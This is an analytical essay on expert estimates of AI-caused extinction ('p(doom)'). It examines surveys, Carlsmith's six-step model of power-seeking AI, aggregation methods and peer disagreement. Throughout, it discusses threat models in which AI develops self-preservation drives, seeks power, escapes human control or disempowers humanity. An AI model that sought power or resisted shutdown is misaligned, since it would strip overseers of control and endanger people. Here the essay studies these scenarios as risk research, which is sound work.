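(The last three columns are average scores from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.)

The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that it won't have goals, that an off switch will work, and that warnings of catastrophe are overblown. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and they want researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

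The beliefs within each camp support one another. Some pairs of answers that seem contradictory can be consistent. Since 43% said the risks are overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% said both. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and often sees 20% quoted in newspapers could agree with both statements. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% thought both that AGI is too far off to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Those two views are harder to reconcile, unless these respondents were thinking of disasters caused by less capable AI.

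Despite the title of his paper, Field didn't ask anyone for a probability. His results show that experts' reasons are mostly consistent with each other, but not what probabilities those experts would give. A member of the "tool" camp might put the risk at 0.01% or at 10%.

### Does ignorance make people less worried?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, which is too low.) People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems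 more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, many sceptics gave low estimates without knowing all the relevant arguments, and would raise those estimates if they read more.

The correlation may also arise because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, for example, was very worried before the talk began.

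The correlation between familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" and calling the risks overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of this correlation. They scored about 1.7 points lower than the other respondents on whether the risks are overstated. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, which Field measured on a five-point scale, these two differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. Most of these safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Recalculating the correlation without them would be a simple way to check whether they produced it.

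Knowing a term is also a crude measure of knowing the idea. Although 63% were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives, so at least 14% accepted roughly the same idea without knowing the term.

Field randomly assigned each respondent a short passage, either one of three warnings about dangerous technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction, and then asked for the ratings again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that ignorance keeps concern low, because just 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, and people learn little about a field from five minutes with an essay. A better test would admit applicants to an oversubscribed AI safety course by lottery and, a year later, compare the estimates of those who got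 in with the estimates of those who didn't.

### Multiplying the steps

Some people publish both their reasons and a calculation that turns them into a number. Carlsmith (2021) worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on existential risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he estimated how likely AI systems were to seize power from humanity by 2070. He split one route to disaster into six steps and gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the six gives the chance of the whole sequence.

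| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that makes plans and understands how gaining power would help it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building versions that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
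| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave a reason for each figure. He put the third step at only 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone released a system. He gave the fifth the same probability because $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the defeat of all humanity. He thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that follows some other path.

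In May 2022 he added a note saying that his probabilities had shifted and his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't say which probabilities had changed or why, and he left the old figures in the text. Those figures multiply to 5%, so they no longer match his estimate.

Faster AI progress can't fully explain the increase in Carlsmith's estimate. If he had become certain that the first step would happen, the total would have risen only from 5.1% to 7.9%, and adding two percentage points for other paths would still leave it just under 10%. He must also have become more worried about a later step or about something outside the six steps.

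The probabilities for the steps didn't have to change much for the total to reach 10%. Raising the first five to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% is enough, and none of those increases is larger than 11 percentage points. Raising all five original probabilities by ten points gives a total of 12%, and lowering them all by ten gives 1.8%. Two people could therefore have similar opinions about every step and still give totals that differ by a factor of nearly seven.

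Carlsmith reported that when he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also said that his best guess varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he was considering at the time. An increase from 5% to just over 10% therefore puts his estimate barely outside the range he had already noticed in himself, although he presumably thought the change was real, since he announced it.

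Much higher estimates are harder to explain as small differences that add up. To get above 90% from six steps, someone would have to give each step an average probability of more than 98%. Carlsmith thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate is in that range, for input on earlier stages of the project. Someone that pessimistic is either nearly certain of every step or, more likely, doesn't think disaster depends on six separate things happening.

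### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Yudkowsky has called this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People rarely feel comfortable assigning a step a 99% probability, so each extra step lowers the total probability. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can't get above about 53% with six steps or 35% with ten, however strong the case for disaster is.

Carlsmith discusses this problem and two others that could bias his result. When estimating a later step, people may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. In a world where AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, for example, governments have probably failed to respond to several warnings, which should make the fifth step more likely than it seems from today. Disaster could also happen without all six steps, so the total is a lower limit even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI.

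He replies that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. A person who asks herself only "Will AI take over?" may not notice that she is assuming companies will release a dangerous system and governments will fail to contain it. Some events do require several things to happen, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. They multiply to 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. This is reassuring but, as he admits, not very strong evidence, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to make the versions agree. Strictly, the two totals are also slightly incoherent. The short version drops the requirement for strong incentives, so its total should be at least as high as the long version's, but it is half a point lower. Rounding easily explains a gap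 that small.

A fairer test would give the six-step version to half of a group of experts and the three-step version to the other half. If the six-step group's overall estimates were much lower, the number of steps would be affecting the answer. Experts could also multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, which is closer to how the worried side of the adversarial collaboration saw the problem. The same reluctance to say 99% would then raise their estimates of the risk.

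### A forum writer's discount

A contributor to an online forum published two estimates a year apart and showed how he reached each one. They illustrate how a person's headline number can relate to the reasons behind it, but he isn't an authority on the risk, so they aren't evidence of how large it is.

He started from 11 claims, each of which would undermine the case for doom if it were true. They included that human-level AI isn't coming soon, that intelligence brings moral goodness, and that people will manage to keep superintelligent AI under control. Working through them gave him a 37.5% chance of doom. (This longer chain led to a much higher figure than Carlsmith's six steps, so length alone doesn't force an estimate down.)

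He felt that 37.5% was far too high and discounted it for three reasons. People have often predicted the end of the world and always been wrong, superforecasters put the risk very low, and AI developers and government officials, who know the most about the technology, didn't seem alarmed. His published p(doom) was 3.38%.

A year later it was 17.42%. His answers to the 11 claims had changed only a little, and not all in the same direction. He had become more hopeful that people would notice a rogue AI in time to stop it, because several alarming incidents had got the attention of companies and governments. Overall, the first stage of the calculation rose from 37.5% to 42.2%.

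Most of the increase came from the discount, which he now thought he had calculated wrongly. He decided that AI researchers warning about their own field had little in common with doomsday prophets, and that insiders had either missed the danger or kept quiet about it. He kept only the superforecasters, whose median was a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and gave them 60% of the weight:

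0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.2% ≈ 17.4%

If he had kept the discount at its original size, his new reasons would have raised his estimate from 3.38% to only about 4%. With the new method and his old reasons, his estimate would have been 15.5%. So nearly all of the fivefold increase came from how he combined his own view with other people's.

He described the 60% weight as largely arbitrary. With the 80% weight he had given superforecasters the year before, the answer would have been about 9%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, an alternative he mentions, would have given about 5% with the 60% weight. He could defend 5%, 9% or 17% without changing his mind about any fact concerning AI.

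Experts who report an all-things-considered view, as Geoffrey Hinton does, must make a similar adjustment, usually in their heads. Carlsmith says he tried to work general doubts of this kind into his six probabilities, including the fact that most people he discusses AI with are worried about it. Discounting his 5% for the same doubts would count them twice.

### The same number for different reasons

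Two experts can agree on a p(doom) while expecting quite different disasters. In August 2020, a survey team wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and got 75 replies. The team asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible:

- A single superintelligent system with hostile goals took over the world.
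- Many AI systems that had learned to seek influence escaped human control.
- AI systems pursued easily measured goals instead of what people cared about.
- AI made a war between humans far more destructive.
- Someone deliberately misused AI.
- Something else happened.

The median probabilities were between 10% and 12.5% for the first five scenarios and 20% for "something else". Few individuals considered all the scenarios about equally likely, though the medians make it look as if the field did. Nearly two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, and every scenario had at least one person who gave it 70% or more.

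Suppose two researchers both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks 70% of that risk comes from a hostile superintelligence, and the other thinks 70% comes from AI-driven war. If a treaty made such a war impossible, the second should cut her estimate to about 3%, while the first should hardly change hers. A reader who knows only that both estimates are 10% can predict little about how either researcher will respond to news.

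The researchers weren't sure of their answers. Their median confidence rating was 2, on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about the odds for a fair die). Confidence was this low even though the team had asked them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

Their reasons had also changed over time. 69% recalled giving the superintelligence scenario a higher probability in their first year in the field than they did now. This doesn't show that they had become less worried overall, because they were told to assume a catastrophe and judge only what caused it. Most of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous few years, so respondents may have shifted some probability to the newer ones.

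A researcher's p(doom) can stay the same while her reasons for it change completely. If she said 10% when she feared only a hostile superintelligence, and still says 10% after learning of four more ways things could go wrong, she must have lowered her estimate for the first by about as much as the others added. She may have honestly revised her estimates, or she may have settled on the number first and found new reasons for it later.

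### Risk and the preferred pace of progress

What people want done about AI should also depend partly on how dangerous they think it is. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The survey also asked what global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower pace.

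If much the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of them put the risk at 10% or more and didn't choose a slower pace. That is at least a third of everyone who put the risk that high. The published totals can't show whether any of them wanted AI to go faster, because 51% and 34% add up to less than 100%.

It is consistent to see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and not want to slow AI development, because the case for slowing down depends on how much that would reduce the risk. Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 10% and thinks a slower pace would reduce it to 9%, while another puts it at 2% and thinks a slower pace would reduce it to 0.5%. The second has more to gain from slowing down, a reduction of 1.5 percentage points rather than 1, although she is much less worried.

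Several other beliefs can make a high estimate fit with a preference for the current pace or a faster one:

- **The benefits are worth the risk.** A researcher may expect AI to cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, so that every year of delay has a terrible cost.
- **The danger comes later.** The question covered only five years, and as a group the researchers didn't expect machines to outperform people at every task until 2042. Someone could want fast progress now and caution later.
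- **More time wouldn't help.** Someone may think that researchers can learn to control powerful AI only by working with powerful AI.
- **Something else would help more.** In the same survey, 72% wanted more AI safety research, so at least 38% wanted more of it without choosing a slower pace.

A common argument against slowing down is that careful companies would fall behind reckless ones. That argument shouldn't explain these answers, because the question was about the worldwide pace of AI development, although some respondents may have overlooked that.

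Many people who see a serious risk from AI also hope for its benefits. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, and nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views.

Views on the pace of AI development have changed little. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that in 2023 roughly 35% wanted a faster pace, roughly 35% wanted a slower one, and 27% were satisfied with the current pace. But the share who wanted a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9% in 2024, which fits the small increase in estimated risk.

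Researchers who agree about a danger can still disagree about the remedy. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They still disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it, and some argued that certain safeguards could do more harm than the problem itself. People who believe that can give a high risk estimate and oppose the policies that seem to follow from it without contradicting themselves.

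People may also choose their beliefs about AI to suit the pace of development they want. In Field's survey, those who wanted AGI soon gave an average score of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn AI off, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. Believing that AI can always be turned off is a good reason to want AGI soon, but someone whose career depends on rapid progress also has a motive to believe it. The two groups' scores would look the same in either case.

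More recent polls suggest greater support for slowing down. Playtech reports that almost 40% of the 103 researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. If this is the same poll, as seems likely, more than a tenth of the participants wanted to stop. Neither figure shows that researchers' views have changed since 2024, because Cybernews polled a more loosely defined group and asked what should happen, whereas AI Impacts asked which pace would make people most optimistic.

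The Cybernews participants combined hope and fear in much the same way. Almost 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect to be good, so at least 12% must have held both views. At least three participants did contradict themselves on another subject, since 23 said that AGI already exists but only 20 said that current methods are enough to build it.

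A survey can show whether someone's p(doom) fits the pace of AI progress she prefers only if it asks for the estimate twice, once assuming that progress doubles in speed and once assuming that it halves. A researcher who answers 10% both times can reasonably ignore extinction when choosing a pace. If she answers 15% for the faster world and 5% for the slower one but still prefers faster progress, she should be able to name a benefit that she thinks outweighs a ten-point increase in extinction risk.

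## What the variation implies for confidence in extinction scenarios

Experts' extinction estimates vary with the wording of the question, the audience and the year, and sometimes for no identifiable reason. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should therefore not base decisions on these estimates. They don't object to people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the forecasts privately. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that "an expert said 10%" isn't one. They write that if somebody announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence.

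### The case against using the numbers

A forecaster can justify a probability by induction from what happened in similar cases, called a reference class. Car insurers use the records of similar drivers, and choosing a slightly different group might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

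Researchers can also deduce a probability from a theory, as they do for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how often much larger ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. No accepted theory connects AI to human extinction in this way. Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate is structured like a deduction, but the probability of each step is his own judgement.

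Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have to ask people to trust their judgement. A good track record would normally help, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at calling elections shows little about skill at forecasting extinction. They add that exaggerating small risks hardly affects a forecaster's score. Suppose F and G both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it, and so does G, except that she never goes below 1%. Write ε for G's minimum, here 0.01. Her answers are wrong for only a fraction ε of events, and on those events F's average advantage under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, is also roughly ε. Therefore:

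F's average advantage over all events ≈ ε × ε = ε²

forecasts needed to detect it ≈ 1 / (ε²)² = 1 / ε⁴ = 100 million

The number is so large because chance differences between two averages shrink only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common measure, F and G would need about a trillion forecasts each.

These huge numbers depend on F and G forecasting different events, and on including all the events where G is accurate. Someone who suspected G could look only at events she put at 1%. In the thought experiment, the true probabilities of those events average 0.5%, so about 10 out of 2,000 would happen, rather than the 20 implied by G's forecasts. Chance would rarely produce a gap that big. A forecaster who exaggerates small risks can therefore be detected, given enough comparable events. It is harder to find 2,000 events comparable to human extinction,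 so this argument depends mostly on the lack of a reference class.

Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. For instance, people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but leave them out because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a sensible rule for making laws, but it doesn't show that the risk is lower than experts say.

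### Why a rough number might still help

Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities let people state their disagreements clearly. In her example, one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. They agree that they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack only a 1% chance, so their estimate might then rise to one in a thousand, while the second person's might rise only to 10.2%.

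The first person's numbers in Hickman's example break the rules of probability. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current estimate of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's starting estimate. But the mistake rather supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have spotted it if the person had only called extinction "very unlikely".

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that numbers make vague fears look precise, and that policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They wrote that this was about a thousand times too high to call optimistic, which implies a limit of around 0.015% for optimism.

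Another reply is that refusing to give a probability only hides the one implied by a decision. Suppose a safety law would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. A government that rejects the law as too expensive is acting as if:

p × 0.5 × $100 trillion < $10 billion, so p < 0.02%

This works only if the government accepts that the law would halve the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. But that is also a judgement about probabilities, and one reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of it when the forecasts are so unreliable. The reader also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

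Perhaps governments don't need an exact estimate and only need to know whether the risk exceeds some low threshold. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* defends this view. The essay argues that precautions and urgent research are justified by even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. This is a lower bar than a 1% chance of extinction. A researcher who expects machines to outperform people at everything by 2042 could easily think that bar has been met and still consider extinction very unlikely.

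An extinction risk above the threshold for action doesn't show that more spending would help. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* objected that companies, universities and some governments already take the risk seriously, and that nobody can do useful research on a technology that doesn't exist yet. If the commenter is right, even a 10% risk might not justify another research grant. An accurate estimate of the risk wouldn't settle this objection, because it is about what people propose to do in response.

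The two sides agree on a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for one-off events, and they want forecasters to publish their reasoning. They think forecasts of AI milestones can help governments, because forecasters can build a track record on them. Hickman also values forecasts for showing who has been right about AI progress. Both sides could support policies that are worth having across a wide range of risk estimates. They disagree mainly about expensive restrictions that make sense only if the risk is fairly high.

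The accuracy an estimate needs depends on its use. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* reviews 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard and finds no single best method for making them, though some methods suit particular purposes better. For example, an insurer needs a fairly accurate probability, but a government choosing which of two dangers to tackle first may only need to know which is more likely.

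### How far apart the tournament's answers were

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence of disagreement is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters had months to persuade each other. At the end, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

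One analyst downloaded the individual answers and found a much wider range. The highest of the 88 superforecasters' estimates was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. The 29 AI experts' answers were closer together but, apart from two outliers, still ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty, a factor of almost a thousand.

The two groups' medians were furthest apart for the near future:

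| Extinction from AI by | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

Ratios can make a disagreement look more important than it is. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means 0.008 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. Few governments would treat those risks differently, although one is a thousand times the other. Estimates of 1% and 12% differ only by a factor of 12, but they mean 80 million and 960 million expected deaths. Disagreement among people who give fairly ordinary percentages therefore matters more for policy than their disagreement with the superforecaster who gave an extremely small probability.

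The short-term results don't help much in deciding whose extinction estimates to trust. Among the tournament's experts, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful relationship between accuracy on short-term questions and long-term estimates of risk. Members of the public who did better on short-term questions tended to give lower extinction estimates, but this is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to questions about extinction.

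### Turning many estimates into one

Suppose five experts put the risk of extinction at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. A government that wants a single number could take the median, which is 5%, or the arithmetic mean, which is 23.2%. Or it could use the geometric mean of the odds. This means converting each probability into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the fifth root and converting back:

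odds = p / (1 − p)

combined odds = (0.0001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.041

combined probability = 0.041 / 1.041 ≈ 4.0%

The three methods also respond differently when one expert becomes more extreme:

| Method | Original answers | Lowest falls to 0.0001% | Highest rises to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 23.2% | 23.2% | 25.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

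The median depends only on the order of the answers, so one careless or dishonest expert can't move it far. But an expert with good evidence for an extreme answer can't move it far either. An expert who finds a serious flaw in a safety system and raises their estimate from 20% to 90% would not change the median.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody can tell which, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. Suppose 20% of the balls in one bag are black, and 0.01% of the balls in another. If a coin toss decides which bag to draw from, the chance of a black ball is the arithmetic mean, about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.5%, and anyone who offered bets on black at those odds would expect to lose money.

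The geometric method can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In an example from the same essay, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives each a third. *Aggregating for accuracy* (2022) also defends the arithmetic mean, which philosophers call linear pooling, on grounds of accuracy.

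The geometric mean of odds suits cases where experts have weighed the evidence differently and a very low or very high answer probably reflects strong evidence. If all five experts hear a fact that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, so the government gets the same result whether it combines the estimates before or after the news. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several methods on about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and this one beat both the median and the arithmetic mean. However, none of the questions was about anything like extinction. The method also fails if any expert answers 0%, because the combined estimate is then 0% whatever the others think.

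None of these methods works properly if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, each finds independent evidence against a catastrophe, and both end at 25%. Someone who started at 50% and knew both pieces of evidence should end at 10%. If both had instead started at 10% and risen to 25% on independent evidence, someone with all the evidence should end at 50%. The same pair of estimates can justify 10%, 25% or 50%, depending on how the experts arrived at them.

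### When experts are unsure about every step

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 analysis by the forum writer Froolow (also published under the name Alex Bates), suggests that uncertainty makes the risk look much lower. Bates adapted Carlsmith's six steps and asked 42 readers of online forums for the probability of each. The question set no deadline and assumed that somebody would invent AGI. Multiplying the average answer for each step gave an 18.7% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI escaping human control.

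Bates then borrowed a method from a paper on why people haven't found alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second and so on, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or higher. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

The results cluster near zero because one low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer can't offset it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the total stays at 1.3% even if the sixth step is certain.

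But most of the fall to 1.6% comes from how Bates averaged the 5,000 results. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, and the arithmetic mean was about 9.6%. If each result describes a world we might be living in, and all are equally likely, then the chance of catastrophe is about 9.6%, by the same reasoning as with the two bags.

Mixing different people's answers also lowers the result. Suppose one person gives each of six steps 50% and another gives each 95%. Their totals are 1.6% and 73.5%, and the arithmetic mean is 37.5%. If a computer instead picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the mean drops to 14.5%. Optimists about one step are often optimists about the others, and mixing the answers ignores this. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead, the arithmetic mean was 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3%.

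The steps may also be connected in reality. A government too weak to regulate AI companies, for example, may also be too weak to shut down a dangerous system. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses models in which humanity has several layers of protection and dies out only if all of them fail. He argues that someone with no idea how strong the layers are should give doom a higher probability than first seems right, because the layers are related. If each of four independent layers has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is about 6%. If the failure of the first raises the chance of each later failure to 80%, the chance that all four fail is about 26%.

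Bates's analysis is more useful for finding where people disagree. On most steps, the 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave answers similar to the whole group's. The big exception was the probability that a misbehaving AI with access to powerful resources would go on to disempower nearly everyone, which averaged 76% among the experts and 57% among all respondents. Better evidence on that step would probably narrow the range of estimates more than another survey of p(doom).

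### Why steady or matching answers can still be wrong

A person can give the same estimate repeatedly and still be wrong. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts both largely kept their views, but their median estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of eight, so the two medians can't both be about right.

Waiting won't settle the question either. Humanity's survival to 2100 would favour a 1% estimate of extinction risk over a 20% estimate by a ratio of only about 1.2 (0.99 to 0.80), and extinction would leave no one to compare the estimates.

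Agreement can show that an estimate is accurate, but only if people reached it separately. AI researchers read the same papers, go to the same conferences and see each other's estimates in the news. Elon Musk even credited Geoffrey Hinton when he gave his own range. If the errors of n people have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent people:

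equivalent number of independent people = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, 241 people are worth about two independent ones, and so are 2,000.

An experiment with AI models shows that agreement can be misleading. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general extinction question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of AI researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

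Kauk concludes that the 241 models' answers are probably not independent judgements. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which may well have included the survey question and its published results. In their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones but didn't give higher estimates. A journalist who asked ten chatbots about the risk could conclude that there is a consensus at 10%, even though the researchers whose writing the models learned from are deeply divided.

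The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to ability, so the higher estimates might reflect a better understanding of the danger. But Kauk found only a correlation, and companies may also train their expensive models differently.

### How far to move towards people who disagree

An expert who learns that equally informed people disagree with her has to decide whether to change her estimate. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where a peer is someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it.

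In an example by the philosopher David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident in her own answer. Her own sum is in doubt, so she can't use it as a reason to dismiss her friend's. Adam Elga defends a similar rule, the equal weight view. Under this rule, each friend should be as confident in her answer as she would have been, before doing the sum, that she would be right if they disagreed. For equally reliable friends, that is 50%.

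Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence of the bill itself. If one friend added it up correctly, the evidence supports her answer, and she has less reason to change her mind than the friend who made a mistake. This seems right but is hard to apply, because a person who has made a mistake usually feels just as sure as one who hasn't.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic's final estimate was 0.12% and the median concerned participant's was 20%. Giving the two equal weight produces 10.1% with the arithmetic mean and 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds. So even people who accept Elga's view could still disagree by a factor of six about the combined estimate.

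The participants might also deny that they were peers. Elga himself notes that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions, so each already has reason to doubt the other's judgement. The sceptics and the concerned participants also disagreed about how fast the world usually changes, but either side could use that as a reason to ignore the other forever.

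Kelly's view may allow one side to stay close to its original estimate. It is less useful to a minister who hasn't worked through the arguments and has to choose between two groups of well-informed people. The disagreement gives her a good reason not to rely on either group's estimate alone.

### What follows from an unstable estimate

Suppose a researcher answers 2%, 10% and 30% when asked about the same risk in three different ways. If her answers contain no information, readers should go back to whatever they believed before hearing them, which might have been 0.1% or 50%. To conclude that the risk is lower than she says, they would need more than her inconsistency; they would need evidence of an upward bias. For example, worried researchers may be more likely to answer surveys. That would be a reason to lower a survey's results even if every respondent gave the same answer each time.

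Poor understanding of the risk doesn't imply that it is high either, although admitting uncertainty can raise an estimate. If someone's best guess is 1%, but she thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, her average is 3.7%. If her original figure was already such an average, admitting that she is unsure doesn't change it. In Bates's analysis, accounting for uncertainty lowered the headline estimate. The effect depends on what the original number meant and how people combine the possibilities.

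The researcher's answers show that her estimate is imprecise. She could honestly say that she thinks the risk is probably between 2% and 30%, a range that still excludes much lower estimates, such as one in a million. Good evidence should also change an imprecise estimate more than a precise one. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,000 heads will barely change her 50% estimate for heads after ten more tosses, but a researcher whose estimate varies with the wording of a question has no such reason to stay at 10%.

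### Two decisions

Imprecision doesn't matter for every decision. Suppose a government could pay $10 billion for a programme of safety tests and incident reporting that would remove one-hundredth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. Count only the 8 billion people alive today, and value each life at $1 million. If p is the risk:

expected benefit = p × 0.01 × 8 billion × $1 million = p × $80 trillion

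The programme is worth $800 billion if the risk is 1% and $16 trillion if it is 20%. It is worth its cost at any risk above 0.0125%, so the median superforecaster and the median AI expert should both support it. A government can therefore go ahead without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

Now suppose the government is considering a ten-year worldwide pause in AI development. It expects the pause to remove a quarter of the risk, but also to delay medical advances that would have saved 100 million lives:

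expected lives saved = p × 0.25 × 8 billion = p × 2 billion

At 1%, the pause would save 20 million lives in expectation but lose 100 million, so the government should reject it. At 20%, it would save 400 million, so the government should go ahead. The break-even point is 5%, in the middle of the experts' range. The decision could even depend on how their estimates are combined. For the five experts who answered 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the arithmetic mean is above the break-even point, the geometric mean of odds gives a probability below it, and the median is exactly at it.

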